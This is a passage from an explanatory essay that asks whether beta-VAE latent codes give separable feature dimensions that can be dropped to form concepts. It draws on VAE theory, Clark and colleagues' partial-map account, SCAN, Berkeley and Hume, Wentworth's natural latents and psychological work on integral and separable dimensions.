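# Whether Beta-VAE Representations Provide Separable Features That Can Be Dropped to Form Abstractions

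## The claim, and how a beta-VAE works

A beta-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder (VAE), is a neural network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the images from those numbers. Training penalizes the amount of information the numbers carry, and "beta" is the weight on that penalty. The network's designers expected this penalty to make each number stand for one feature of the scene, such as the colour of a wall or the position of an object. Researchers at DeepMind introduced the beta-VAE in 2016 as a way for a machine to find the basic features of the visual world without labels.

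One account of concepts depends on that expectation. In *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions*, a DeepMind report, Clark, Lerchner and colleagues (2021) treat a concept as a description with some of its features missing. Their example is the concept of a cannonball, which is black, round and heavy but has no specified position, so it applies to cannonballs anywhere in a picture. Abstraction therefore means dropping whole feature dimensions, and Clark and colleagues hold that the dimensions must be separable for this to be meaningful and useful. They propose beta-VAE as a source of such dimensions, describing it as "designed with an inductive bias towards separable representations". An inductive bias is a learning method's built-in tendency to settle on some solutions over others.

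*SCAN* (Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a related model of concepts with pictures of a room that contains one object. Four features vary from picture to picture: object identity, object colour, floor colour and wall colour. These features are called generative factors because together they determine the image.

Suppose that a network encodes every picture of the room as four numbers, one for each factor. Such a code is called disentangled. We can form the concept of a red-walled room by keeping the number for wall colour and leaving the other three unspecified. The concept then covers any object, in any colour, on any floor. Now suppose that the code is entangled, meaning that it mixes factors across its numbers, and that two of the four numbers each depend on both wall colour and object colour. Keeping both numbers also fixes the object's colour, which makes the concept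 too narrow. Dropping either one loses part of the information about the wall.

The claim divides into three premises:

1. Concepts form by dropping dimensions, and this requires the dimensions to be separable.
2. A beta-VAE produces separable dimensions.
3. Removing those dimensions yields useful concepts.

Each premise could fail while the others hold. Clark and colleagues' mathematics requires separable dimensions, but they leave open how well beta-VAE performs, writing that the question "requires substantial experimentation". They also allow a weaker condition, in which a group of dimensions carries one feature and is dropped together. As for usefulness, they limit their account to what they call base concepts, such as colours, shapes and positions. A concept like "tiger" would need further machinery. Even for simple scenes, separable dimensions are not necessarily useful. A network could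 separate floor colour from wall colour perfectly and still have no dimension for the property a task depends on, such as whether the object is fragile.

### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and outputs a short list of numbers, called the code. The decoder takes the code and outputs an image. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder's image resembles the original. Each number in the code is called a latent dimension. In the first beta-VAE experiments, an image had 4,096 pixels and the code had ten latent dimensions, so the code was too short to store each pixel separately.

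An ordinary autoencoder assigns each image a single point in the space of codes. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, which assigns each image a probability distribution over codes, called the posterior. In the standard design, the posterior is a Gaussian with diagonal covariance, so each latent dimension has its own mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ, with no correlation between dimensions. For the room with four latent dimensions, the encoder would output four means and four standard deviations per picture. The mean is the encoder's estimate, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty in that estimate.

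The diagonal form describes the uncertainty about one image, and Kingma and Welling adopted it as a simplifying choice. It does not guarantee separability, because an encoder can satisfy it exactly while every dimension mixes wall colour with object colour.

The other distribution in the design is the prior, which is the same for every image. It is a standard Gaussian with independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To generate a new image, one draws a code from the prior and passes it to the decoder.

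*The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) describes training step by step. The encoder reads an image and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code. These define the posterior, and the training program measures how far it lies from the prior. To draw a random code z from the posterior, the program samples a noise value ε from a standard Gaussian for each dimension and computes z = μ + σε. The decoder receives this code, and the program scores how probable the original image is under the decoder's output. The program then adjusts both networks to raise that score and reduce the distance from the prior. Computing z this way lets the adjustment pass back through the sampling step to the encoder.

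The noise limits how much information a latent dimension can carry. If σ is large compared with the differences between the encoded means of different images, the decoder cannot use that dimension to distinguish them.

### The KL divergence

The measure of distance from the prior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. With a diagonal Gaussian posterior and a standard Gaussian prior, the total is a sum over latent dimensions. Kingma and Welling derive a closed form, which for one dimension reads:

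KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The result is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

For a picture of the room, the encoder might output a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in a latent dimension that encodes wall colour. This is a fairly confident estimate well away from zero. Then μ² is 2.25, σ² is 0.04 and ln σ² is about −3.22, so the KL divergence is ½ (2.25 + 0.04 − 1 + 3.22), or about 2.25 nats. Roughly half of this comes from the mean's distance from zero and half from the small standard deviation.

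For a dimension that encodes nothing, the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every picture. The formula gives ½ (0 + 1 − 1 − 0), which is zero. The decoder receives only noise from this dimension and learns to ignore it.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) explains that a dimension can carry more information only if the means spread out across images or the standard deviations shrink, and both changes raise the KL divergence. The average KL divergence over the dataset is therefore an upper limit on the information that the code carries per image. The actual amount can be lower. For example, an encoder that output a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for every image would have a KL divergence of 2.25 nats but convey nothing about the image, although training would tend to remove this waste.

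The same average can be used to test which dimensions a trained network uses. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, class a dimension as informative if its average KL divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, and as non-informative if the average is negligible. These dimensions are usually called active and inactive. Lang and colleagues add that an active dimension need not have a meaning a person can read. A dimension that mixes wall colour with object colour would pass the test.

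### The beta-VAE objective

Training a beta-VAE maximises the following quantity, on average over the images:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, z is a code drawn from the posterior q(z|x), p(z) is the prior, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards posteriors that stay close to the prior, and so favours codes that carry little information. Beta sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When beta is 1, this is the ordinary VAE objective, and when beta is above 1, it penalises informative codes more heavily.

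In the worked example, the wall-colour dimension added a penalty of 2.25 nats. With beta at 4, the penalty is about 9 nats. Keeping the dimension active is then worthwhile only if knowing the wall colour raises the log-probability of the picture by more than 9 nats, compared with leaving that dimension at the prior. Wall colour would probably do so because a wall fills a large part of the image, but the colour of a very small object might not. Higgins and colleagues met this problem in the SCAN work, where beta-VAE lost crucial information about the scene on some datasets, particularly when that information occupied a small share of the pixels. They replaced the pixel-by-pixel comparison with a comparison of higher-level features from another network. The problem matters for concepts because a factor can't be kept or dropped if it is missing from the code.

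No term in the beta-VAE objective refers to generative factors. Shaikh and colleagues observe that nothing in an ordinary VAE pushes it to use one dimension per feature, and that beta-VAE tries to add this pressure by weighting the KL penalty more heavily. Their own model instead uses labels for colour, size, shape and position during training, and assigns each of these features to a dimension in advance. A heavier penalty might merely shrink the code, so we still need an argument for why it should separate features.

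*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016) introduced the objective without calling it beta-VAE. It was motivated by the idea from neuroscience that the visual system reduces redundancy in its input and learns statistically independent components. In the paper, the task is to reconstruct the input as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below a limit. Beta is the multiplier that enforces the limit.

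The main test used 737,280 synthetic images of a heart, an oval or a square, which varied in horizontal position, vertical position, scale and rotation. With beta at 4, five of the ten latent dimensions became active and the other five stayed at the prior. Two of the active dimensions encoded position, one encoded scale and two encoded rotation. The two rotation dimensions behaved roughly like a sine and a cosine, so dropping only one would leave some information about the angle. Rotation therefore needs a group of dimensions, which Clark and colleagues allow. None of the five active dimensions was dedicated to shape, and the paper left discrete factors to future work. Object identity in the toy room is also a discrete factor.

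*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name a year later and extended the method to photographs of celebrities and images of chairs and 3D faces. The paper defines a disentangled representation as one in which single latent units respond to single generative factors and are relatively invariant to the others. It presents the link between a high beta and disentanglement as a hypothesis and tests it experimentally.

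The right value of beta was 4 for the simple shapes, 5 for the chairs, 20 for the 3D faces and 250 for the celebrities. It depends on the data and the network, and Higgins and colleagues found no way to calculate it directly. They recommend choosing it with the help of some labels or, where there are none, by inspecting the images that each latent dimension produces. Training needs no labels, but choosing by inspection relies on a person who already knows what a separate feature looks like. High values also tend to blur the reconstructions, because the code no longer holds enough information to reproduce fine detail.

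Some newer methods still use beta-VAE as a component. For instance, Lang and colleagues propose an objective that reduces to the beta-VAE objective when two of its settings are zero.

### Latent traversals

Higgins and colleagues recommend inspecting the code with a latent traversal. A researcher encodes one picture of the room, then replaces the value of one latent dimension with a series of others, usually from −3 to 3, which covers nearly all of the standard Gaussian prior. The researcher holds the remaining dimensions fixed, decodes each altered code and compares the resulting images. If only the wall changes colour, the dimension controls wall colour. If the object changes colour too, the dimension is entangled. If nothing changes, the dimension is probably inactive.

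Burgess and colleagues used traversals to compare an ordinary VAE with a beta-VAE (beta = 150) on images of a single blob in varying positions. The beta-VAE represented the two position factors in two dimensions, and small steps along either dimension moved the blob smoothly. The ordinary VAE spread the same factors over four dimensions. The blob mostly moved smoothly along these too, but at some points a small step made it jump, and some images near those points showed two blobs.

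Traversals need no record of the true factors, and *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) describes them as still widely used. But each traversal starts from one image, and a dimension that changes only the wall in that image may change the object in another. Lang and colleagues reduce this dependence on the starting image by repeating the traversal for every input and measuring how much each output feature varies. They also found that a range centred on the input's code works better than a fixed one, because a fixed range can miss the region where the codes lie.

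A traversal shows what a dimension changes in the decoded image, but not whether other dimensions carry the same factor. In the ordinary VAE of the blob experiment, four dimensions shared the information about position. Someone who varied one of them and saw the blob move could mistake it for the only position dimension, but dropping it would leave much of the position information in the code.

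## Abstraction as dropping feature dimensions

Clark and colleagues first develop their account of concepts using features with named values, such as black or heavy, where dropping a feature is easy to define. They then replace the named values with the real numbers in a beta-VAE's code, which requires an extra rule for when two numbers count as the same.

### Concepts as partial maps

The first stage has four features: colour, shape, weight and position. Each has a short list of possible values. A concept is a partial map from features to values, meaning a rule that assigns a value to some features and may assign none to the rest. The concept of a cannonball is:

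CANNONBALL = {(colour, black), (shape, circle), (weight, heavy)}

Position has no entry. The lists contain five colours, four shapes, three weights and five positions, which gives 300 complete descriptions. If any feature may also be missing, there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 720 concepts.

These concepts are ordered by how much they specify. One concept lies below another if the other contains all its entries. CIRCLE, whose only entry is a shape, lies below CANNONBALL and applies to more things. The universal concept, which has no entries and applies to everything, is at the bottom. The complete descriptions, which Clark and colleagues call instances, are at the top. A concept's extension is the set of instances it covers.

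The meet of two concepts is the most specific concept that lies below both, so it keeps what they share. A red balloon is a light red circle, so its meet with CANNONBALL is CIRCLE. The join works in the opposite direction and combines entries, so the join of RED and CIRCLE is a red circle. CANNONBALL and RED BALLOON have no join because their colours and weights conflict. Any two concepts have a meet, although it may be the universal concept. Clark and colleagues therefore treat the meet as the basic operation for discovering concepts from examples, but note that a practical system would also have to consider how useful each concept is.

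A missing entry differs in form from an entry that lists every possible value, but both cover exactly the same instances. "Any colour" might mean that colour matters but every colour will do, whereas "unspecified" suggests that colour is irrelevant. Clark and colleagues keep missing entries because this approach also works for real numbers, where no finite interval contains every value.

### From named values to real numbers

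In the second stage, an instance is a point in the latent space of a beta-VAE, given by one real number per latent dimension. These dimensions replace colour, shape and the other named features. Dropping a feature means leaving out its number.

Exact equality is too strict a test for real numbers. Clark and colleagues consider two instances with values of 3.15 and 3.16 on a colour dimension. If the meet keeps only identical values, it drops colour even though the two colours are almost the same. Since real-valued codes rarely match exactly, nearly every meet would be the universal concept.

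We could instead let an entry be a set of numbers whose largest and smallest members differ by at most epsilon. If epsilon is at least 0.01, the meet can record 3.15 and 3.16 as {3.15, 3.16}. When two values differ by more than epsilon, no permitted set contains both, so the meet drops that dimension. Without this limit, the meet could record any two values, however far apart, and would never drop a dimension.

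Suppose that a disentangled code describes two pictures of the toy room and that epsilon is 0.1:

| Latent dimension | Image A | Image B | Difference | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Keep |
| Object colour | −1.20 | −1.15 | 0.05 | Keep |
| Floor colour | 0.40 | −1.30 | 1.70 | Drop |
| Wall colour | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.30 | Drop |

The resulting concept is this kind of object in roughly this colour, on any floor and against any wall. Requiring exact equality would have dropped the object's colour as well. With unrestricted sets, all four dimensions would have kept an entry, and the concept would have covered only the eight combinations of one object, two object colours, two floors and two walls.

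Joins can fail on sets of separate points. If black is {0.10, 0.16} in one concept and {0.13, 0.19} in another, the sets share no member, so the join fails even though both describe black. Clark and colleagues therefore require convexity, meaning that if two values belong to a concept, so does every value between them. The entries become the intervals from 0.10 to 0.16 and from 0.13 to 0.19, and the join is their overlap. For object colour in the worked example, the meet becomes the interval from −1.20 to −1.15. The intervals still have a maximum length, because otherwise the meet would again drop nothing.

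Another option is to cut each dimension into fixed buckets, which brings back the named values of the first stage. But a cut can separate nearly equal values. For example, a cut at −1.18 would put the object colours of images A and B in different buckets.

All of this assumes exact encoder values, but a beta-VAE gives a distribution for each dimension. Clark and colleagues sketch a probabilistic meet, which looks for the shortest interval likely to contain the values for both images. If no interval within the maximum length reaches a threshold such as 90%, the meet drops the dimension. The maximum length therefore has to account for the encoder's uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and two identical means, an interval must be about 0.78 wide to contain both values with 90% probability. A maximum length of 0.1 would drop that dimension even for two encodings of the same wall.

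### Why the axes matter

The worked example also shows why this method needs separable dimensions. Suppose that another code stores the same information about the same two pictures, but mixes the object's colour, c, with the wall's colour, w. In place of c and w it has two dimensions:

p = (c + w)/√2 and q = (c − w)/√2

Image A has p = 0.21 and q = −1.91, and image B has p = −0.67 and q = −0.95. The images differ by 0.88 on p and 0.95 on q, so the meet drops both dimensions. The meet keeps the kind of object but loses its colour, even though the two objects are nearly the same colour and the code contains enough information to show that they are.

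This supports a limited form of the first premise. If a system forms a concept by comparing examples one dimension at a time and dropping the dimensions that differ, then the dimensions have to separate the features. But the mixed code could still support the concept of a red-walled room. The wall's colour equals (p − q)/√2, so a system that had learned this formula could calculate the colour for any picture and check whether it fell in the red range. It would keep every dimension and ignore the object's colour. A system can therefore have a concept without separable dimensions, though it needs them to form one by dropping. Their advantage is that the system can find the shared feature from two examples without first learning a formula for it.

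### Concepts as probability distributions

SCAN, short for Symbol-Concept Association Network, is a system that learns concepts on top of a beta-VAE. Its designers, Higgins and colleagues, define a concept as an assignment of probability distributions to a subset of the latent dimensions:

C = {(k, pₖ(zₖ)) | k ∈ S}

Here S is the set of dimensions that matter to the concept, and pₖ is the distribution for dimension k. Each dimension in S gets a narrow distribution, and every other dimension returns to the prior, the standard Gaussian. In the worked example, the object and its colour would have narrow distributions near 0.9 and −1.18, while floor and wall colour would each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

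A dropped dimension has a KL divergence of zero from the prior, just like an inactive dimension in the code for an image. In this version, "unspecified" means having a particular distribution, in which some values are more likely than others, rather than having no entry.

The definition comes with three operators for moving between concepts. In the examples below, the features are size, shape and colour, and an underscore marks a dropped feature.

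| Operator | What it does | Example | Closest operation in Clark and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Combines the entries of two concepts that specify different dimensions | {small, _, _} AND {_, round, _} = {small, round, _} | Join |
| IN COMMON | Keeps the entries that two concepts share | {small, round, _} IN COMMON {_, round, red} = {_, round, _} | Meet |
| IGNORE | Removes the entries of one concept from a more specific one | {small, round, _} IGNORE {_, round, _} = {small, _, _} | Set difference |

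AND produces more specific concepts, while IN COMMON and IGNORE produce more general ones. For example, Higgins and colleagues suggest forming the concept of small blue things from "blueberry" IN COMMON "bluebell" or "blueberry" IGNORE "round".

Taken literally, IN COMMON has the same problem as exact equality, because two slightly different distributions for "round" count as different entries. SCAN avoids this in practice by training a network to carry out the operators.

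### Qualities that cannot exist apart

George Berkeley's *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) describes the standard view of abstraction at the time in terms close to a meet. The mind notices that Peter, James and John resemble one another, leaves out whatever is peculiar to each, and keeps what is common to all. The result is supposed to be an abstract idea of man, which includes colour but no particular colour, and stature but no particular stature.

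Berkeley denied having any such idea. He could imagine a hand or a nose apart from the body, because either could exist apart from it, but he could not conceive separately "those qualities which it is impossible should exist so separated". Any man he imagined had to be tall, short or middle-sized, and any motion had to be fast or slow. His main target was John Locke's general idea of a triangle, which was neither equilateral nor scalene but "all and none of these at once".

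A version of this objection applies to the toy room. A beta-VAE's decoder can't draw a suitcase that has no colour, just as nobody can paint one. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* interprets Berkeley as holding that there can be no "partial" idea, because every idea we sense or imagine has a full set of properties. A partial map might look like exactly what he ruled out.

The concept {(object, suitcase)} escapes Berkeley's objection, however, because it is a description and not an image. It leaves colour unspecified, so it covers suitcases of every colour rather than depicting a colourless one. Berkeley allowed something very similar. He conceded that we can "consider a figure merely as triangular" without attending to its particular angles, so a geometer who proves a theorem from a drawing of a right-angled triangle may apply it to all triangles, provided that the proof never mentions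 the right angle. In his account, a particular idea becomes general by standing for all others of its sort. SCAN illustrates a concept in much the same way. It fills in the missing values and produces pictures of particular suitcases, each with a definite colour.

In *Of abstract ideas*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume agreed with Berkeley and raised a harder problem for separable dimensions. When we look at a globe of white marble, he wrote, we receive only an impression of white colour arranged in a certain form, and we cannot separate the colour from the form. If we then see a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble, we notice that the white globe resembles the black globe in shape and the white cube in colour. In what Hume called a distinction of reason, we think about the white globe's shape by forming an idea of both its shape and its colour while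 attending to its resemblance to the black globe.

If he was right, we distinguish colour from shape by comparing things, and could not do so from any one of them alone. Whether a network trained without labels puts colour and shape in separate dimensions also depends partly on how its examples vary. If the dataset contained only white globes and black cubes, a single number would describe every picture, so training would not favour using one dimension for colour and another for shape.

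Hume's account also offers an alternative to dropping, in which the thinker keeps the whole idea and compares it with others. The formula for recovering wall colour from the mixed code works similarly. In a footnote, Hume adds that blue and green resemble each other more than blue and scarlet do, although blue and green are both simple and share no separable part. Exact matching of named values cannot accommodate this example, but intervals can, because blue and green can be close together on one dimension without sharing a component.

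### Features that depend on other features

Many features apply only to some instances, unlike those discussed so far. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) gives an example from Spaceshapes, a set of synthetic images, in which the dimension for phase is active only when the shape is a moon.

A concept defined as a partial map can leave out phase, but an instance in Clark and colleagues' account has a number on every dimension, so an image without a moon must have a meaningless phase value. Suppose the encoder outputs 0 for such images and a certain moon has a phase value of 0.05. With epsilon at 0.1, the meet of an image of that moon and an image without a moon would keep phase, as though both images showed things with a similar phase. Dropping shape from the concept of a crescent moon also causes a problem, because the remaining concept specifies a crescent phase for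 things that may not be moons.

*Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement* (2021) proposes arranging the dimensions in a tree. A discrete feature such as shape sits above the features that depend on it, and each image activates only the dimensions along its own path. The paper compares this to a user interface in which some sliders appear only after the user selects a certain button. Dropping shape would therefore require dropping the features that depend on it, such as phase. This rule is sensible, but it means that the dimensions can no longer be dropped one at a time in any order.

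Relational concepts, such as an object that is the same colour as the wall, are a more serious difficulty. In the toy room, the object and the wall can each have any of 16 colours, so the colours match in 16 of the 256 possible pairs. Clark and colleagues define a concept as a conjunction of properties, each of which concerns a single dimension. If we drop either colour, we lose the comparison, but keeping both and allowing every colour in each admits all 256 pairs. Lists of alternatives don't help, because allowing "red or blue" for both the object and the wall also admits a red object against a blue wall.

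If both colour dimensions use the same scale, the object matches the wall when q, the scaled difference between them, is close to zero. The mixed code can therefore form this concept by keeping q and dropping p. This makes it the better code for this concept, even though it lost the shared object colour in the earlier example. No single set of axes suits every concept, and a code with one dimension per generative factor suits concepts that concern the factors separately.

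Clark and colleagues restrict their account to base concepts and regard meets and joins as only a minimal way of combining them. They leave open what further processes would build a complex concept like TIGER, or how perception could ground an abstract one like DEMOCRACY. Even the cannonball example goes slightly beyond what a beta-VAE could learn from still images, because weight is not visible. They note that the code could also include information from movement and force, which might supply the weight feature.

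### Filling in the missing values

A system can recognise a red-walled room by checking only the wall, but to imagine one it must also supply an object, an object colour and a floor. SCAN draws each of these from the prior, independently of the others and of the wall. Higgins and colleagues chose this method because it produces varied examples of each concept.

The toy room suits the method because its designers varied the factors independently, so any object can appear in any colour on any floor. Features in real data are often correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gives the example of foot size and body height. If a code has one dimension for each, and the prior treats them as independent, the decoder will generate every combination, including some that fall outside the data.

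Suppose that height and foot size are each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.8. We form the concept of a tall person by fixing height at 2 and dropping foot size. If we then sample foot size from its prior, this person has smaller-than-average feet half of the time. In the actual population, people of that height have a mean foot size of 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and only about 0.4% have smaller-than-average feet. The error comes from assuming that foot size is independent of height, not from giving it a separate dimension.

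*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) also distinguishes recovering the underlying factors from learning statistically independent components. It criticises earlier work for treating the two as the same goal, and observes that independence clearly fails for realistic data. A code might therefore keep separate dimensions for correlated factors. To fill in a dropped dimension, the system would then draw from the values that are likely given the dimensions it kept. This would require learning how the dimensions are related, so dropping one would be harder than drawing a value from a fixed distribution.

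Staying within the data is not always desirable. Clark and colleagues want their account to include PINK ELEPHANT, a concept that people can form without having seen an example, so they define extensions over points in the agent's internal code and not over things in the world. If we ask for something pink and draw its shape from the prior, we may get an elephant, which is useful for imagination but a mistake if we want to predict which pink things we will meet. An independent prior does not distinguish a new combination from an impossible one, such as a phase for a shape that isn't a moon. This mainly affects usefulness, the third premise, since a system can recognise examples of a concept without filling anything in.

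### Keeping what is relevant far away

Dropping dimensions explains what a concept leaves out, but gives limited guidance on which ones to drop. The meet depends on the examples it receives, so if two pictures happen to share a wall colour, the concept includes that colour. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed a rival account that starts with what to keep. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he defines abstraction as keeping the information relevant to things "far away" and throwing out the rest.

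Let X be the detailed state of one part of the world, and let Y be everything far from it. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if it predicts Y as well as X does:

P(Y | f(X)) = P(Y | X)

"Far" can mean far in space, in time or in a network of causes. For instance, an astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as single points, because at that distance each star's effect depends almost entirely on its total mass and centre of mass. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because only the numbers they represent affect what appears on the screen.

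The star's total mass is the sum of the masses of all its parts, so we couldn't obtain it from a list of those masses by keeping some entries and dropping others. A beta-VAE's encoder also calculates each latent dimension from many pixels, so it differs from Wentworth's approach less in this respect than in what information it keeps. A beta-VAE keeps information that helps to rebuild the image, so it favours features that fill many pixels. Wentworth's criterion would keep the position of a light switch, which may occupy very few pixels but determine whether the next room is dark.

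Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make the idea more exact. They divide the observable world into parts and look for a hidden variable that meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts are independent once we know the variable. The second, redundancy, is that we can determine the variable from any one part. A variable that meets both is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk doesn't help us predict the state of another. The colour of a bicycle meets the redundancy condition to the extent that we can work it out from any small patch of a photograph.

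The two conditions give a guarantee that dropping dimensions does not. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the observable parts but use different hidden variables, each of which satisfies mediation. If the first agent's variable is natural, it is a function of the second agent's. Each part alone determines the first agent's variable, so that variable is information the parts share. Any information the parts share must pass through a mediating variable, so the second agent's variable must contain it. Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker conditions give this guarantee without further assumptions, and that approximate versions of the conditions give an approximate guarantee.

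But a natural latent doesn't always exist. With two parts, an exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either part alone and the parts are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases in practice are usually approximate. Whether a natural latent exists also depends on how we choose the parts. The colour of a plain wall can be worked out from any patch of it, so the colour may be a natural latent over patches of wall. It is not one over the whole picture of the toy room, because we can't infer the wall's colour from a patch of floor.

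The theory is still incomplete. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, reviews an earlier version and finds that several central arguments lacked formal proofs, though it does prove two theorems. In a chain of variables that each depend only on the one before, information about the start can only stay the same or shrink at each step. The telephone theorem shows that a summary of what survives settles towards a fixed limit. The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem applies to sparsely connected systems. If a short summary captures everything such a system reveals about its parameters, then most of its variables follow distributions from the exponential family, a group that is easy to work with mathematically. It is unclear how much this second theorem matters for abstraction. *The Plan* (2025), an update on Wentworth's research programme, calls natural latents a "major foothold"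 on the problem, though the programme's main focus has since moved elsewhere. *Condensation* introduces a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, which also aims to explain which hidden variables a learner should use.

This account also has a problem with the choice of axes. In an example from Erik and colleagues, we can estimate a rotating gear's speed and temperature from any small patch of it, so both are redundant. The same is true of any weighted sum of the two. Redundancy therefore determines which information to keep, but it does not determine how to divide that information into dimensions. Wentworth's programme adds the hypothesis that most learners settle on a nearly discrete set of abstractions, which includes speed and temperature but excludes arbitrary mixtures of them. A learner that stored only mixtures still could not drop the temperature and keep the speed.

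## What it means for dimensions to be separable

Clark and colleagues' method needs separable dimensions, but "separable" has at least five meanings. In psychology, it means that people can attend to the dimensions one at a time. In machine learning, it can mean that a code's dimensions are statistically independent, that each factor has its own dimension, that parts of the code change independently when the world changes, or that a simple formula can recover each factor from the code. A code can meet only some of these standards, and dropping dimensions does not require all of them.

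### Separable and integral dimensions

The psychological meaning comes from experiments on how people judge similarity. In *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, Burns (2014) traces it to a disagreement over how to measure the distance between two stimuli that differ by Δx on one dimension and Δy on another. The Euclidean distance, √(Δx² + Δy²), is the length of a straight line between them. The city-block distance, |Δx| + |Δy|, is the length of a walk between them along a grid of streets. In 1950 Attneave found that city-block distances better explained how people compared parallelograms of different sizes and tilts, but in 1958 Torgerson found strong support for Euclidean distances when people compared colour chips that varied in brightness and saturation.

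Rotating the axes can change the city-block distance between two images, but not the Euclidean distance. Images A and B of the toy room differ by 0.05 in object colour and 1.30 in wall colour, so their city-block distance is 1.35. In the mixed code, which turns these two axes by 45 degrees, it is about 1.8. The Euclidean distance is 1.30 in both codes. If people's judgements follow city-block distances, one set of axes fits them better than any other, but if they follow Euclidean distances, every rotation of the axes fits equally well.

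In *Half a century of research on Garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, Algom and Fitousi credit the psychologist Wendell Garner with the consensus definition of separability. Garner and Felfoldy's 1970 test measures how fast people sort stimuli by one dimension, such as brightness. In the control task, only brightness varies. In the redundant task, saturation varies in step with brightness. In the filtering task, saturation varies independently and participants have to ignore it. Dimensions are integral if people are faster in the redundant task and slower in the filtering task than in the control task, and separable if people are equally fast in all three.

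Burns reports that the brightness and saturation of a single colour chip produced both effects. When one chip varied in brightness and a second chip beside it varied in saturation, the effects disappeared. Whether the effects appear therefore depends on how a stimulus combines two dimensions as well as on which dimensions they are. The effects can also be asymmetric. In one experiment, listeners could attend to the pitch of a syllable and ignore its consonant, but could not do the reverse.

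Dimensions can be integral without being confused with each other. *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions* (1988) found evidence that pitch and loudness are integral even when scaled so that the perceived value of each stays constant as the other varies. Kemler Nelson (1993), in *Processing Integral Dimensions*, likewise holds that hue, saturation and brightness are true psychological dimensions even though people process them as a whole. Garner's distinction thus concerns how people process a stimulus. A network could store hue and brightness in two separate dimensions whether or not people can attend to them separately.

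### Domains in conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, makes the distinction part of a geometric theory of concepts, in which a conceptual space is a collection of quality dimensions such as temperature, weight and pitch. As *Interacting Conceptual Spaces I* (2017) summarises the theory, dimensions are integral if giving an object a value on one requires giving it a value on another, as with hue and brightness, and separable otherwise, as with hue and height. A set of integral dimensions forms a domain, such as colour. Distances are Euclidean within a domain and city-block between domains.

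In this framework, *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) defines a concept on a subset of the domains and extends it to the full space by discarding the others. Dropping the colour domain would then remove hue, saturation and brightness together. Clark and colleagues allow something similar when they accept separable subspaces in place of single dimensions.

Clark and colleagues point out, however, that Gärdenfors defines "separable" differently from *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018), which bases its definition on transformations of the world. Taken literally, Gärdenfors's condition is too strict for the toy room. Nothing in the room can have a shape without having a colour, so shape and colour would be integral. Burns notes a similar difficulty in psychology, where the size and tilt of a parallelogram always occur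 together but were among the first dimensions researchers classed as separable.

The condition is also stricter than dropping a dimension requires. The concept DARK specifies brightness but not hue. Every dark blue object has both, but a description can include one without the other. Berkeley's objection does not apply to the concept of a suitcase for the same reason.

### Statistical independence

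Two latent dimensions are statistically independent if knowing the value of one tells us nothing about the other:

p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁) p(z₂)

Burns explains that Ashby and Townsend's general recognition theory, a model of perception, separates two conditions that earlier work had confused. Perceptual independence means that, for a single stimulus, the uncertainty about one dimension is independent of the uncertainty about the other. Perceptual separability means that the distribution for one dimension stays the same when the stimulus changes on the other. A VAE's diagonal posterior builds in the counterpart of perceptual independence. Dropping a feature requires something closer to perceptual separability, so that changing the wall's colour does not change the code for the object's colour.

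Independence across the whole dataset doesn't guarantee this either. Suppose that object colour c and wall colour w are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian. A plot of c against w is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the mixed dimensions p and q are independent too, even though each depends on both colours. This is a simple case of the ambiguity behind the theorem that unlabelled data cannot identify the true factors without further assumptions.

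With other distributions, rotation can change the shape of the cloud. If each colour is uniform between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees makes a diamond. When p is at its maximum, q must be zero, but when p is zero, q can be anywhere between −1.41 and 1.41. The two dimensions are uncorrelated but no longer independent.

Correlated factors cause the opposite problem. Gärdenfors observes that ripeness and colour covary in the space of fruits, yet we can still paint an unripe tomato red. Height and foot size, which had a correlation of 0.8 in the earlier example, are also different features despite their correlation. A code that insisted on independence could keep height, h, but would have to replace foot size, f, with something like:

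r = (f − 0.8h)/0.6

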